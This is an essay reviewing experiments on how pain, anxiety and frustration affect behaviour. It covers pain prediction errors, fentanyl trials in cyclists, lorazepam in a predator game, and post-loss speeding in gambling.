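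Many parts of the brain respond to pain whether or not it is expected, so the experimenters set three conditions for identifying an error signal. The signal had to be stronger after pain than after no pain. It had to be weaker the more the person had expected pain, whether or not pain followed. It also had to be the same for pain and no pain when the person fully expected the outcome. Only the periaqueductal grey, a small region in the midbrain, met all three conditions. The ventral striatum did not, although it tracked errors in predicting money in a separate experiment.

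This is good evidence that the human brain computes something like the bracketed part of Seymour's rule. It does not show that the signal made the volunteers switch shapes, because a scanner only records activity. It provides even less evidence about whether they switched because of how the heat felt.

### Learning to end continuous pain

Seymour expects lasting pain to work differently. It usually makes people rest, but they also need to find out how to stop it, which would be harder if the pain took all their attention. *The control of tonic pain by active relief learning* (Zhang et al., 2018) tested whether pain eases while people learn how to get relief.

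In the first experiment, 19 volunteers had a probe strapped to the left arm and heated to about 44°C, which hurt but did not burn them. On each trial, they saw one of two pictures and pressed a left or right button. The correct button cooled the probe for four seconds on 80% of trials for one picture and 60% for the other. In other sessions, they got the same sequence of pictures and relief but pressed whichever button the screen indicated.

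On average, people rated the pain almost identically whether or not they had control. Their ratings did seem to depend on uncertainty, which Zhang and colleagues measured by averaging the size of each person's recent prediction errors. Someone whose last few guesses had been badly wrong counted as very uncertain. In the sessions with a real choice, people reported slightly less pain when they were more uncertain, but the average correlation was only −0.18 and barely significant. The correlation was weaker in the sessions without a choice, though the difference could easily have been chance.

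In this experiment people rated their pain only after relief had failed to come, so disappointment might have affected their ratings. The second experiment avoided this by having 23 new volunteers rate their pain after each choice but before the result. There were now three pictures, and the chance of relief from each drifted between 20% and 80%, which kept people uncertain throughout. Again, people rated their pain lower when they were more uncertain. This measure of uncertainty predicted their ratings better than the alternatives did.

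The two experiments agree, but uncertain moments also absorb people's attention, so distraction may explain the drop in pain. Zhang and colleagues treat the uncertainty signal as a kind of attention, so they would not see this as a rival explanation. They concede that their measure cannot separate uncertainty that learning could resolve from randomness, and dulling pain would have little use when learning cannot help. In both experiments, pain drove people to seek relief, then eased a little while they worked out how to get it.

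People may also feel less pain after doing something that has no effect on its cause. Bergin, Tucker and colleagues (2021), in *"Taking action" to reduce pain*, gave 21 volunteers a shock at the elbow each time they moved their wrist from side to side. Without telling them, the experimenters gave a much weaker shock if the wrist was bent at a certain angle. Eight volunteers came to use that angle more. The other 13 changed their movement in ways that did not weaken the shock, yet the group as a whole reported less pain by the end. Bergin and colleagues conclude that taking action was enough to relieve the pain. But the study had no comparison group that received the shocks without being free to change their movement, so it is hard to say how much acting contributed. The result is relevant to Seymour's model because it shows that people can settle on a protective habit that does not reduce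 the harm.

### Attention to pain and to other goals

A chess player with a toothache may not notice it until the game is over. According to the goal-pursuit account of pain, commitment to another goal prioritizes information about that goal and makes information about pain less accessible. Pain should therefore draw less attention when a person is absorbed in something else. Conversely, a person whose main goal is to avoid pain should notice signs of it more readily.

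Becker, Navratilova and colleagues (2018), in *Emotional and Motivational Pain Processing*, review experiments that support both halves of the account. Schrooten, Van Damme and colleagues (2012), in *Nonpain goal pursuit inhibits attentional bias to pain*, found that people pursuing another goal paid less attention to visual cues that pain was coming. In other experiments, people who were trying to avoid pain paid more attention to such cues. People who had lost control over a painful stimulus and kept trying to regain it became more afraid and did worse at a second task. Much of this work measures attention to warnings of pain, which are probably easier to ignore than pain itself.

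*Cognitive performance in pain is predicted by effort, not goal desire*, by Jayne Pickering and two colleagues, tested the account with real pain. Fifty-six students did mental multiplication, such as 4 × 17, with one hand in water that was either painfully cold (8°C) or comfortably warm (30°C). They had 4.5 seconds for each question. In some blocks of 15 questions they earned a penny for each correct answer, and in others 50p for every three. Before collecting data, the experimenters registered their prediction that pain would lower scores when the reward was small but not when it was large.

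The prediction failed. Students got 58.1% of the questions right in pain and 59.6% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. The larger reward raised scores slightly, from 58.0% to 59.7%, but it helped no more in cold water than in warm. Because pain had so little effect for the reward to counteract, the experiment is a weak test of whether a goal can protect people from distraction by pain.

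The students had also rated how much they wanted the money and, at the end, how hard they had tried. Reported effort predicted their scores, with correlations between 0.41 and 0.53 in three of the four conditions. Wanting the money did not, which makes sense because a person can want £15 very much and still be unable to multiply any faster. Almost everyone wanted the £15, which left little variation that could correlate with scores, but desire for the smaller sum varied widely and did not predict scores either.

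The effort result came from an exploratory analysis that the experimenters had not preregistered. Students saw their score after every block and rated their effort only after the last one, so those who did well may have concluded that they had tried hard. A better experiment would vary effort directly, or at least hide the scores.

The experimenters replaced two people who could not endure the cold water. This was reasonable in a study of arithmetic, but it excluded the two people whom pain had clearly stopped from pursuing the goal. The results cover only the 56 students who could keep going.

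### Rewards that compete with avoidance

In experiments on avoidance, people can choose whether to accept pain. Van Damme, Van Ryckeghem and colleagues (2012) gave volunteers two tasks, one of which could bring a painful stimulus, and let them skip any trial. Half the volunteers could win money by doing the painful task. They avoided it less often than the others, and their fear of the pain was less closely related to how much they avoided it.

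In *Competing goals attenuate avoidance behavior in the context of pain*, Claes, Karos and colleagues (2014) measured the change in choices more closely. They analysed data from 50 people who moved a joystick in two directions, one of which sometimes brought a shock lasting a fiftieth of a second. Beforehand, each person set the shock to the strongest level they were willing to tolerate. In one part of the experiment, the painful movement also earned lottery tickets for a €50 prize. In each part, people had four chances to choose their own direction.

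| | Shock only | Shock and lottery tickets |
|---|---|---|
| Never chose the painful movement | 56% | 20% |
| Chose it all four times | 4% | 28% |

People were also slower to start the painful movement than the safe one, but not when they could win tickets. The chance to win tickets did not change their fear of the movement or how painful and unpleasant they rated the shock. Even when the painful movement earned them nothing, 44% chose it at least once. Claes and colleagues attributed this to curiosity, since the shock came only some of the time when the computer told people which way to move.

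Fear also poorly predicted who would accept the shock for the tickets. The number of painful choices was barely correlated with fear (−0.06), but it was correlated with the importance people gave to avoiding pain (−0.51). However, people rated importance after making their choices, so they may have inferred their priorities from those choices. A follow-up experiment, *Pain avoidance versus reward seeking*, grouped people by the goal they called more important. Those who put the reward first chose the painful movement most often and those who put avoiding pain first chose it least, but their priorities had no effect on their fear.

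Claes and colleagues admit that their question about fear was close to asking whether people expected pain, an expectation the lottery tickets could hardly have changed. Pittig and Dehler (2019), in *Same fear responses, less avoidance*, provide a useful check on the result because they also measured sweating, which increases with arousal. They assigned 223 people to three groups and gave them 40 choices between a safe option and one that brought a shock 70% of the time. For two groups, the risky option also offered a better chance of a larger reward. The group without rewards increasingly avoided the risky option, while the other two groups chose both options about equally often.

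The groups did not differ in how strongly they expected a shock or how much they sweated when they saw the picture that came before it, and a Bayesian analysis favoured "no difference" by at least five to one. The experimenters then stopped the shocks without announcing it. People who had earned rewards kept choosing the formerly risky option, even in the group whose rewards had also stopped, so they discovered sooner that it was safe. The rewards were imaginary, and the experimenters asked people to choose a shock that was "unpleasant, but not painful". The experiment therefore tested fear of something unpleasant, and its relevance to pain depends on the similar results with painful shocks.

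Rewards may even leave people more afraid. *A dimensional measure of safety behavior* set out to replicate a pattern in which a reward leads people to protect themselves less from a shock and their fear then rises, as one would expect when people have accepted a risk.

In these experiments, people feared the shock as much as before but more of them accepted it, so for most of them a gain could outweigh the fear. The 20% who never accepted the shock for lottery tickets might still have accepted it for a larger prize. According to Wiech and Tracey, brain-scanning experiments in which people weighed money against shocks suggest that pain and reward interact, so the effect of a given amount of pain on the value of an offer depends on how much money comes with it.

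Seymour expects pain to drop when people put a reward first, but the shock felt the same to Claes's volunteers with or without lottery tickets as a reward. In a later joystick experiment, *Modulation of attention to pain by goal-directed action* (2023), a reward changed neither people's fear of the painful movement nor the brain's response to the shock, although the experimenters had predicted a weaker response. However, Becker and colleagues cite experiments in which money, music and pleasant smells reduced pain. One possible explanation is that the joystick tasks didn't require people to suppress a reflex, which is the situation where Seymour's argument is strongest.

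He also proposes that behaviour, rather than what people say, should be the ultimate measure of pain. The volunteers said the shock hurt just as much when it came with lottery tickets, but an observer who saw only their joystick choices might conclude that it hurt less. An observer can infer how bad a pain is from a person's choices only by knowing what else that person wants.

### What safe pain leaves out

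Volunteers in these experiments know that the pain is harmless. They have read a consent form, often choose the intensity themselves, and can leave at any time. Pain from an injury, however, is a sign that continuing may make the injury worse. Someone who accepts a shock for a lottery ticket does not risk a torn ligament, so accepting may be sensible, but we can infer little from that choice about whether the same person would keep running on a bad knee.

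The rewards are also small, so it is hard to say whether the experiments overstate or understate how readily pain stops people from pursuing other goals. Stronger pain might stop people who would continue through a mild shock, but people might endure pain for a job or a child's safety that they would not accept for a lottery ticket. Ethical limits prevent experimenters from testing either extreme. Claes and colleagues add that people with chronic pain seldom choose between pain and no pain. An evening with friends may bring them more pain than usual, but they would still be in pain if they stayed at home.

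A joystick task also differs from running in its timing. The shock comes immediately after the movement, while a runner's knee may not hurt until the next day. Seymour's rule can in principle trace pain back through a long series of events, but only with repeated experience, and the runner may injure her knee before she has had enough.

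## Drug trials that weaken pain or anxiety

The joystick experiments changed what people could gain by accepting pain, but not the pain itself. Drug trials instead keep the goal the same and weaken pain, anxiety or the nerve signals that contribute to them.

Removing a signal is a better test of whether it causes behaviour than watching the two rise and fall together. Lactic acid is a good example. Scientists, coaches and athletes have blamed it for tired muscles for about a century, because muscles tend to become more acidic as they lose force. In *Lactic acidosis*, Cairns and Lindinger (2025) argue that this correlation has misled people about the cause. They describe a recording of volunteers repeatedly straining one leg as hard as they could for five minutes. In the first 15 seconds, the muscles lost about 10% of their force while becoming slightly less acidic. Later the acidity levelled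 off but the force kept falling, and just after the exercise the acidity rose further while the force was recovering, so acid could not have been the only cause.

Removing pain or anxiety with a drug is a more direct test, but people who know they have taken a drug may act differently for that reason alone. Experimenters therefore give some participants a placebo and hide from everyone involved who received which. Other effects of the drug are harder to rule out, and most of the dispute about the following experiments is about them.

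### Cycling with less feedback from the legs

Group III and group IV muscle afferents are thin nerve fibres that carry signals from the muscles to the spinal cord and brain. Some respond mainly to movement and pressure, others to chemicals that build up in a working muscle. The physiologist Markus Amann and his co-workers suspected that these signals make the brain drive the muscles less hard than it could.

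In *Somatosensory feedback from the limbs exerts inhibitory influences on central neural drive*, Amann, Proctor and colleagues (2008) first tried injecting lidocaine, a local anaesthetic, into the lower backs of eight trained cyclists before a 5 km time trial on a stationary bicycle. The riders rated their leg discomfort at 6.8 instead of 8.4 on a ten-point scale, but they took 4% longer to finish. Lidocaine also blocks the nerves that run to the muscles, and it weakened the riders' thighs by 22%, so their finishing times could not show whether less feedback from the legs makes a rider bolder. They did, however, drive their muscles harder than usual relative to what their weakened legs could do.

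The next experiment used fentanyl, an opioid painkiller. A small dose in the spinal canal blocks part of the signal from the leg muscles to the brain without weakening the legs. In *Opioid-mediated muscle afferents inhibit central motor drive and limit peripheral muscle fatigue* (2009), Amann, Proctor and colleagues had eight cyclists ride 5 km under each of three conditions, in random order: no injection, fentanyl, and a placebo injection of salt water into a ligament of the lower back. Electrodes on the thigh recorded how strongly the riders activated their muscles.

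With fentanyl, the riders activated their muscles 12% more and produced 6% more power in the first half of the ride than with the placebo. In the second half, their muscle activation was about the same as with the placebo, but their power was 11% lower. To measure fatigue, the experimenters stimulated the nerve to the thigh with a magnetic pulse before and after each ride and recorded how hard the muscle contracted. Riders cannot strengthen this contraction by trying harder. Its force fell by 46% after the fentanyl ride and 33% after the placebo ride.

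The riders finished in nearly the same time as usual but had trouble walking afterwards. Amann and Dempsey explain in *When fatiguing cycling muscles complain, the brain insightfully responds!* that without the normal feedback, the riders overestimated what they could do and chose a pace they could not keep up.

In *Implications of group III and IV muscle afferents for high-intensity endurance exercise*, Amann, Blain and colleagues (2011) had seven men pedal against a fixed load of about 318 watts, 80% of their peak power, until they could not continue. Unlike riders in a time trial, the men could not slow down when they had pushed too hard. They lasted 8.7 minutes with a placebo. With fentanyl they lasted 6.8 minutes, and their thigh muscles lost force about two-thirds faster. If the muscle feedback that fentanyl weakens only held people back, the men should have lasted longer with the drug.

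### Why the riders did not simply go faster

The same nerves also help to regulate breathing and circulation. In the fixed-load experiment, the men on fentanyl breathed too little to clear the carbon dioxide they were producing. Their blood pressure was 8% lower on average and their heart rate 10% lower, and their blood carried less oxygen. Legs tire faster when they get less oxygen. Fentanyl released the riders from a restraint but also impaired their muscles' oxygen supply, and in the 5 km ride the two effects roughly cancelled out.

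In *The role of group III/IV afferent feedback*, Jenkins, Ha and colleagues (2026) confirmed the effect on oxygen in 14 people who cycled at three fixed loads, breathing either ordinary or thin air. Fentanyl reduced breathing by about 3 litres a minute. In thin air, when the body has less oxygen to spare, it lowered blood oxygen saturation by 3 to 5 percentage points. It changed neither measure at rest.

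To separate the two effects, Hureau, Weavil and colleagues gave eight male cyclists pure oxygen to breathe during two 5 km rides, one with fentanyl and one without (*Pharmacological attenuation of group III/IV muscle afferents improves endurance performance*, 2019). With oxygen delivery to the legs now equal, the drug cut the riders' average time from 479 seconds to 463. All eight improved, though one by only 0.2%. After the fentanyl ride, their muscles were again more fatigued, having lost 54% of their force instead of 39%.

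This is the best evidence that feedback from the legs slows cyclists down. But Hureau and colleagues describe no placebo injection before the comparison ride, a weakness the earlier trials did not have. The riders probably knew when they had received the drug, and a cyclist who expects to go faster may start harder. Fentanyl blocks only about half of the signal, so the full effect of the nerves could be larger than 3%.

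### Was the missing signal pain?

Although fentanyl is a painkiller, the signal missing when the riders went out too fast was probably mostly feedback about ordinary conditions in their muscles, rather than pain. *On the Influence of Group III/IV Muscle Afferent Feedback* (Amann, Wan and colleagues, 2020) describes two kinds of chemically sensitive nerve fibres. One kind responds to the chemical conditions in a muscle during harmless exercise, even when it is strenuous. The other kind, the pain fibres, responds only to much higher concentrations of these chemicals, such as those that build up when a muscle loses its blood supply, and is largely inactive during normal cycling. The timing is also evidence against pain as the main explanation, because in the oxygen experiment riders on fentanyl were already producing more power within ten seconds of the start, when their legs had barely begun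 to hurt.

People rate exercise as considerably less hard when fentanyl has blocked the signal, and Amann and colleagues think this could be one reason people drive their muscles harder on the drug. But the signal also seems to act on the brain more directly. During eight minutes of hard cycling, the pathway from the brain's motor cortex to the muscles became more excitable with fentanyl but not without it. The nerves could therefore reduce a rider's power by changing the motor cortex in a way he doesn't feel, and his lower rating of effort with fentanyl would be a side effect.

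Other physiologists doubt that these nerves limit performance at all. In *Task Failure during Exercise to Exhaustion in Normoxia and Hypoxia*, Torres-Peralta, Morales-Alamo and colleagues (2016) consider the fentanyl results hard to interpret, because the drug's effects on breathing and circulation vary with the intensity and length of the exercise. They strengthened the signal instead of blocking it. Eleven men cycled to exhaustion with cuffs around their thighs. As soon as the men gave up, the cuffs inflated and stopped the blood flow, trapping waste products in the muscles. After 10 or 60 seconds, the cuffs opened and the men sprinted for 10 seconds.

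The men produced 23% more power when they sprinted after the longer wait, even though waste products kept building up while the cuffs were tight. If the signal restrains people, they should have sprinted worse. The result fits poorly with Amann's account, and arguably even worse with the idea that pain stops people, since cutting off the blood supply activates the pain fibres. However, the men's thigh muscles showed 24% less electrical activity during the later sprint, as Amann would predict. A ten-second sprint is also less demanding than seven or eight minutes of pacing.

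### Whether people stop at a fixed level of fatigue

Amann's group proposed that the brain uses this feedback to keep muscle fatigue below a critical threshold. In one experiment, they varied the oxygen in the blood of eight trained cyclists. The time the cyclists could keep going varied fourfold, but their muscles had always lost between 31.7% and 34.2% of their force when they stopped. Amann and Dempsey add that an exhausted muscle can keep working if an experimenter stimulates its nerve electrically. People seem to stop while their muscles can still do more, and the riders on fentanyl used up more of that remaining capacity than usual.

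*Is the End-Exercise Potentiated-Twitch Decrement a Regulated Variable?* (Ramos-Jiménez, Rubio-Valles and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the evidence for such a threshold and found that the level of fatigue varies a good deal between tasks. Cyclists lost 40% of their muscle force in a 4 km time trial but only 29% over 40 km. Trail runners showed the opposite pattern, with more fatigue after the longest races. People who exercised one leg to exhaustion lost 44%, compared with 33% for those who used both. Amann's group does not claim that one threshold applies to every task, and a stable level within a single task is still possible. Some of the differences may also arise because fatigue was measured late, since muscles recover a lot in the first minute or two.

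Two experiments in the review bear more directly on feelings. In one, hard arm exercise beforehand cut the time people could cycle from 7.5 minutes to 4.3, and they stopped with less leg fatigue than usual. The faster their discomfort rose, the sooner they stopped. In the other, 90 minutes of mental work shortened a ride to exhaustion from 754 seconds to 640. The riders' hearts and lungs responded normally, but the riding felt harder. Neither result proves that the feeling stopped anyone, since the mental work may also have left people bored and less willing to try. They do show that people can give up before their muscles reach the usual level of fatigue.

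Ramos-Jiménez and colleagues suggest, as a hypothesis for others to test, that the brain limits the combined strength of the signals from the muscles and the sense of effort. Nobody has recorded the nerve signals and the loss of muscle force at the same time in a person exercising. Most of the studies had between 7 and 16 participants. Six of the studies that support the feedback account come from one research group, and four of the negative studies come from another, so differences in method may explain part of the disagreement.

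Trials of ordinary painkillers have given conflicting results. *Tramadol does not improve performance or impair motor function in trained cyclists* gave 16 highly trained cyclists 100 mg of the opioid tramadol or a placebo before an hour of steady riding and a 15 km time trial. Their times were almost identical, at 1,474 seconds with the drug and 1,483 without. The riders reported the same amount of pain in both conditions, so the trial did not test the effect of reducing pain. *Tramadol is a performance-enhancing drug in highly trained cyclists* tested the same dose in 27 riders and found that it improved performance. For paracetamol, Hureau and colleagues cite a gain in a 16 km time trial about half as large as the one they found with fentanyl.

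### Collecting tokens near a predator

Anxiety is easier to study when being cautious means giving up a reward. In *Amygdala Lesions Reduce Anxiety-like Behavior*, Korn, Vunder and colleagues (2017) used a computer game with 240 rounds, in which players move around a grid and collect tokens worth money. A predator sleeps in one corner and may wake at any moment, while the opposite corner is safe. If the predator catches a player, the player loses every token from that round. The colour of the frame indicates how likely the predator is to wake, but players have to learn what the colours mean.

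A sensible player becomes more careful as a round goes on, because she has more to lose. Suppose that fetching one more token carries a 10% risk of capture, and that she is otherwise safe in her corner. If she already has n tokens, her average gain from going is:

0.9 × (n + 1) − n = 0.9 − 0.1n

Going gains her 0.7 of a token on average when she has 2 tokens but loses her 0.3 when she has 12, so with 12 she should stay where she is. Korn and colleagues call this growing caution "loss adaptation". Their main measure was the increase in time players spent in the safe quarter of the grid over the first 15 seconds of a round.

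Korn and colleagues gave 60 people either 1 mg of lorazepam or a placebo and analysed the results of 59. Lorazepam is a benzodiazepine, the class of drug that restores punished behaviour in animals. In the game, players on the placebo moved towards safety as they collected more tokens, and players on lorazepam did so less. Late in a round, those on lorazepam stayed closer to the predator and collected more tokens. The researchers had registered this main measure in advance, so they could not have chosen it because it gave a result.

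The growing stakes affected the behaviour of players on lorazepam less, but the drug did not make them reckless in general. Averaged over the whole round, the two groups spent similar amounts of time in the safe quarter, and they did not differ detectably in how they responded to more and less dangerous predators. They also gave similar estimates of how likely each predator was to wake, so players on lorazepam seem to have understood the danger as well as the others.

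Benzodiazepines are sedatives, but drowsiness explains the results poorly. People's eye movements slow when these drugs make them sleepy, yet eye movement speed was the same in both groups, and both fled equally fast when the predator woke. In Gray and McNaughton's terms, the drug reduced anxiety about approaching a danger but did not impair escape from it.

The players did not necessarily feel less anxious. Korn and colleagues write of "anxiety-like behavior" and recommend distinguishing behaviour from the experience of anxiety. They also note that one cannot tell from the game whether a player fears the predator less or wants the tokens more.

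The players on lorazepam were bolder and picked up more tokens than players on the placebo, but they also lost more to the predator, so both groups kept about the same number. Similarly, the cyclists on fentanyl started fast and finished slowly, and their overall time was ordinary, although their legs were more tired.

### The twins with amygdala damage

Korn and colleagues also tested 40-year-old identical twin sisters with Urbach-Wiethe disease, the rare condition that damaged the well-known patient S.M.'s amygdala, a region deep in the brain that helps people respond to threats. In both twins, calcium deposits had destroyed most of the amygdala on both sides of the brain. Compared with 17 healthy women of about the same age, the twins moved towards safety less as their potential losses grew, stayed nearer the predator late in a round, and moved faster in the open.

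They did not underestimate the danger and, if anything, rated the most dangerous predator as more likely to wake than the other women did. They escaped about as quickly as the other women when it woke, and the number of tokens they ended up with did not differ.

The study had only two patients, and identical twins share their genes and much of their upbringing, so the second twin adds less evidence than an unrelated patient would. Each twin played 240 rounds, enough to measure her own behavior precisely, but we learn little from them about how much other people with the same damage would vary. A score that combined all seven of the game's measures fell just short of statistical significance. The disease also develops slowly from childhood, which gives the rest of the brain years to adapt, whereas lorazepam acts within a couple of hours.

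In an earlier experiment with the same game, seven patients with damage to the hippocampus, which is next to the amygdala, had shown a similar failure to become more cautious. That result fits Gray's theory, because he thought the hippocampus was central to the behavioural inhibition system. The twins' result is harder to reconcile with research on rats and mice, in which damage to the amygdala made animals more cautious when a visible reward was at stake.

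## Experiments on frustration when a goal is blocked

Experiments on frustration usually create the feeling by taking away a reward that a person or an animal has learned to expect. In the 1950s the psychologist Abram Amsel trained hungry rats to run down one runway for food and then down a second runway for more. When he left out the food in the first runway, the rats ran faster down the second. *Escalating frustration* (Eben, Chen and colleagues, 2025) adds that the rats became more aggressive, for example by biting the experimenter.

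Psychologists use the term "frustrative nonreward" for the reaction when an expected reward fails to arrive, disappears or becomes unreachable. Amsel's frustrated rats pursued food harder, which fits poorly with the idea that frustration restrains people. But they were pursuing different food, at the end of a second runway, rather than the food they had missed. The experiment therefore doesn't show that frustration makes an animal persist with a goal that no longer brings a reward.

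Amsel's critics offered a simpler explanation, that eating slows a rat down for a while, so the rats that found no food only looked fast by comparison. *Frustrative nonreward* (Green, Leibenluft and colleagues, 2026) reviews the experiments that followed. Some matched the rewards, and animals still responded more vigorously when a signal had led them to expect food that didn't come. Another experiment varied the delay between the missed food and the next chance to respond. After two seconds, animals that had missed food responded faster than animals that had eaten. After 20 seconds, the difference was gone. Amsel and his critics were each partly right, because the frustrated animals had slowed down and the fed animals had sped up.

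### Three ways to frustrate people

Experimenters studying people can omit a reward, impose a loss or block the way to a reward. To study omission, they might scan volunteers' brains when expected orange juice does not arrive. In a social version, volunteers play an online game of catch and rate their distress after the other players stop throwing them the ball.

Experimenters often study loss with a rigged reaction-time task that takes points away after 60% of correct answers. They record brain activity and measure how fast participants respond on the next trial. In one such experiment, a stronger brain rhythm after an unexpected loss was associated with faster responses on the next trial, and a weaker rhythm with more reported frustration. Response speed may therefore not be a reliable measure of how frustrated someone feels.

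Experimenters can block a reward by making a button stop working. According to Green and colleagues, people report more frustration when this happens than when a reward is omitted or lost, especially when they are close to the reward. Experimenters can also measure persistence by counting how often people press the disabled button. Adolescents with major depression pressed it fewer times than other adolescents.

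### Blocking people close to a reward

People who are close to a goal have usually also put in a lot of work, so it is hard to tell whether closeness or effort makes failure frustrating. In *The neural signature of escalating frustration in humans*, Yu, Mobbs and colleagues (2014) separated the two with a task in which volunteers tried to collect the four quarters of a coin. The computer gave them up to three quarters for free, so they needed between one and four rounds to complete the coin. In each round they pressed a button to show which way some arrows pointed. At any point the computer could announce that they had been too slow and had lost the coin, although most of these failures were predetermined.

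A volunteer who failed the only round she needed to win was as close to the coin as one who failed the last of four rounds, but she had done less work. The volunteers pressed a button to confirm each result, and a sensor measured how hard they pressed, though pressing harder could not win them anything.

When their goal was blocked, people reported more frustration and pressed harder if they were closer to the coin or had put more effort into winning it. In a second experiment, closeness and effort also affected the response to failure in several brain regions, including the periaqueductal grey, the region that tracked errors in predicting pain. Yu and colleagues suggest that frustration serves to energise people. But people also wanted the coin more when they were close to it or had worked for it, and that desire could have made them press harder.

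Eben and colleagues repeated the task with 32 people and added sensors on the muscles used for smiling and frowning.

| Measure | Yu and colleagues | Eben and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Reported motivation | Rose with nearness and effort | Same |
| Speed on the arrow task | Rose with nearness and effort | Same |
| Reported frustration after failure | Rose with nearness and effort | Same |
| Force of the confirming press | Rose with nearness and effort | No valid data |
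| Reported surprise after failure | No effect | Rose with nearness only |
| Time taken to confirm failure | No effect | No effect in the original analysis, but slower near the reward in an exploratory one |
| Smiling and frowning muscles | Not measured | No difference between winning and failing |

The sensors sometimes recorded no force when someone pressed the button, probably because the person's fingers were not fully on them. Eben and colleagues therefore discarded all the force data, so the finding that frustrated people press harder remains untested. Green and colleagues write that the new study replicated the "subjective and behavioral effects", but the only behavioural effect it replicated was faster responding before the failure.

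The ratings replicated well, but they have weaknesses. People gave them at the end of the experiment while looking at pictures of each stage, so they may have reported how frustrating they thought each stage should be rather than how frustrated they had felt. Average motivation and average frustration correlated at 0.97 across the ten stages, so their effects are almost impossible to separate. Facial muscle activity could have provided a check on the ratings, but 32 people may have been too few to reveal a difference.

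### Faster bets after a loss

Gambling produces many small disappointments in quick succession. In *Winning and Losing*, Verbruggen, Chambers and colleagues (2016) ran five experiments in which 180 students chose between a guaranteed number of points and a gamble for more, such as 50 points for sure or a one-in-four chance of 200. After seeing the result, the students pressed a key to start the next round. In the first experiment, they took an average of 485 milliseconds to press it after losing a gamble, 573 after winning one and 669 after declining to gamble. Across the experiments, they pressed it sooner when they had missed a larger prize.

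The students hurried after a loss, even though people often slow down after a mistake. They rated their chances of winning lower after a loss than after a win, so they were not hurrying because they felt due for a win. After losing a gamble, they also hurried in an unrelated task that earned no points, judging whether a circle was dark or light. When Verbruggen and colleagues added an occasional signal to withhold the response in this task, the students still started the task sooner after a loss and made slightly more errors. By the next gamble, however, the loss no longer had a clear effect on their speed.

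There is less evidence that a feeling caused the hurry. Students rated their pleasure at 16 out of 100 after a loss and 73 after a win. But they did not start the next round significantly sooner after the losses that displeased them most than after other losses. *Post-loss speeding and neurophysiological markers of action preparation and outcome processing* describes the hurry as a form of avoidance, because starting a new round may help people get over the last one.

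Eben, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *A direct and conceptual replication of post-loss speeding when gambling*, found the same speeding after losses in 19 students in a laboratory and 86 people online. They then tried two guessing games with equal numbers of wins and losses. The 24 students who guessed which door hid a prize started the next round about equally fast after losses and wins, but the 97 people who played a similar card game online started faster after losses.

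The dispute over Amsel's rats has a parallel in research on people. Dyson (2024), in *Post-loss speeding or post-win slowing*, argues that people respond faster after losing than after winning mainly because they slow down after a win. He had 96 students play a dice game rigged so that they won 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. As wins became more common, the time they took to respond after a win fell from 667 to 453 milliseconds, while the time they took after a loss fell only from 500 to 422.

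In the card game, people took 469 milliseconds to continue after a loss, 513 after a win and 548 after a round with nothing at stake. Slowing after wins therefore cannot fully explain why people continued faster after losses than after wins. Gambling itself seems to speed people up, and losing speeds them up further.

*Winning and losing in online gambling* (Chen, Doekemeijer and colleagues, 2022) looked for the same effect outside the laboratory, in more than ten million rounds of an online dice game that 2,713 people played for money. After a loss, players made their first move sooner than after a win, but they were also much more likely to stop playing. The most involved players were 1.24 times as likely as usual to stop after a loss, but only 0.17 times as likely after a win. Players raised their stakes slightly after wins but not after losses. A loss may therefore speed up the players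 who continue and make others quit. The data don't include how players felt, and some may have stopped because they ran out of money.

### Whether frustration later reduces effort

When a television remote stops working, people press the button harder and eventually give up. In *Frustration brake failure hypothesis of substance use disorders*, Mármol Contreras, Sanchez Rivas and colleagues (2026) argue that frustration explains both responses. They call its later effect, which leads people to give up, the "frustration brake" and propose that this brake fails in some people with addictions.

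This claim could mean that effort depends on how frustrated a person is, rising with mild frustration and falling when it becomes severe. It could also mean that effort depends on how long the obstacle has lasted. The two versions make different predictions when someone is furious within a second or only mildly irritated after an hour.

The evidence that people briefly try harder is fairly good. Besides the experiments on gambling, *The dynamics of frustration* (Fung, Mobbs and Camerer, 2018) describes a 1993 experiment by Otis and Ley in which people earned money by pressing a lever with enough force. When the payments stopped, people pressed a separate reset lever harder, although it had no effect on their earnings. The increase was very large (1.38 standard deviations) when the delay was 5 seconds and almost zero (0.04) when it was 20 seconds. This suggests that the extra vigour is brief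 in people, as it was in the animals.

There is much less evidence that frustration later reduces effort. Mármol Contreras and colleagues write that people "consistently suppress motivated behavior" when frustration persists. They consider the two-phase effect the best-supported part of their hypothesis. But Green and colleagues, who include two of the same researchers, know of no human study that has directly tested whether frustration makes people disengage from a reward and look for another.

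*The point of no return in the Emotional Stop-Signal Task* provides some indirect evidence from an experiment with four blocks of trials. Average frustration rose from 2.46 in the second block to 3.46 in the third, while average motivation fell from 3.06 to 2.37. Motivation stayed low in the fourth block, even though the task had become fair by then. However, motivation had already fallen from 3.65 to 3.06 between the first two blocks, when frustration hardly changed, so boredom could explain part of the decline. Ratings of motivation also may not match how hard people tried.

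Fung and colleagues suggest a reason why the extra vigour might end. They define frustration as a simple difference, which applies whenever a person gets less than expected:

frustration = reward expected − reward received

Suppose a woman expects £10 and gets nothing, so her frustration is 10. If each failure halves the reward she expects, her frustration after the next three failures will be 5, 2.5 and 1.25. She stops trying harder because she no longer expects much. On this account, she might give up when barely frustrated, whereas the brake hypothesis predicts that she will give up when very frustrated.

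Fung and colleagues proposed measuring the grip force of 40 people during runs of success and failure to test whether vigour changes with expectation. To learn why people quit, experimenters would also need to ask them, shortly before they quit, how frustrated they are and how likely they think success is. According to Carver and Scheier's theory, people's expectation of success should predict quitting better than their frustration does.

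### What animals add

Experiments on rats provide clearer evidence that disappointment can turn an animal away from a reward. In one experiment that Green and colleagues review, rats learned that one lever was paired with 12 food pellets and another with 2. The experimenters then cut the larger reward to 2 pellets, and the rats came to prefer the lever that had always been paired with 2. When the experimenters shut down part of the hippocampus, the rats kept choosing the lever that had once been paired with more food.

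When experimenters give rats very sweet water for ten sessions and then switch to a weaker solution, the rats drink less of it than rats that have only ever had the weaker one. Their drinking recovers over the next few sessions. Benzodiazepines reduce the drop, but only once the rats have some experience of the weaker solution. Green and colleagues explain the drop as an approach-avoidance conflict, in which the hungry rat needs the sugar but finds the drink unpleasant because it is worse than expected.

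However, the rats drank less from the first session with the weaker solution, and Amsel's rats ran faster straight away. Whether frustration speeds up or suppresses behaviour may therefore depend on what the animal is doing as well as how long the frustration lasts. Past experience matters too, since animals used to irregular rewards keep trying for longer when the rewards stop.

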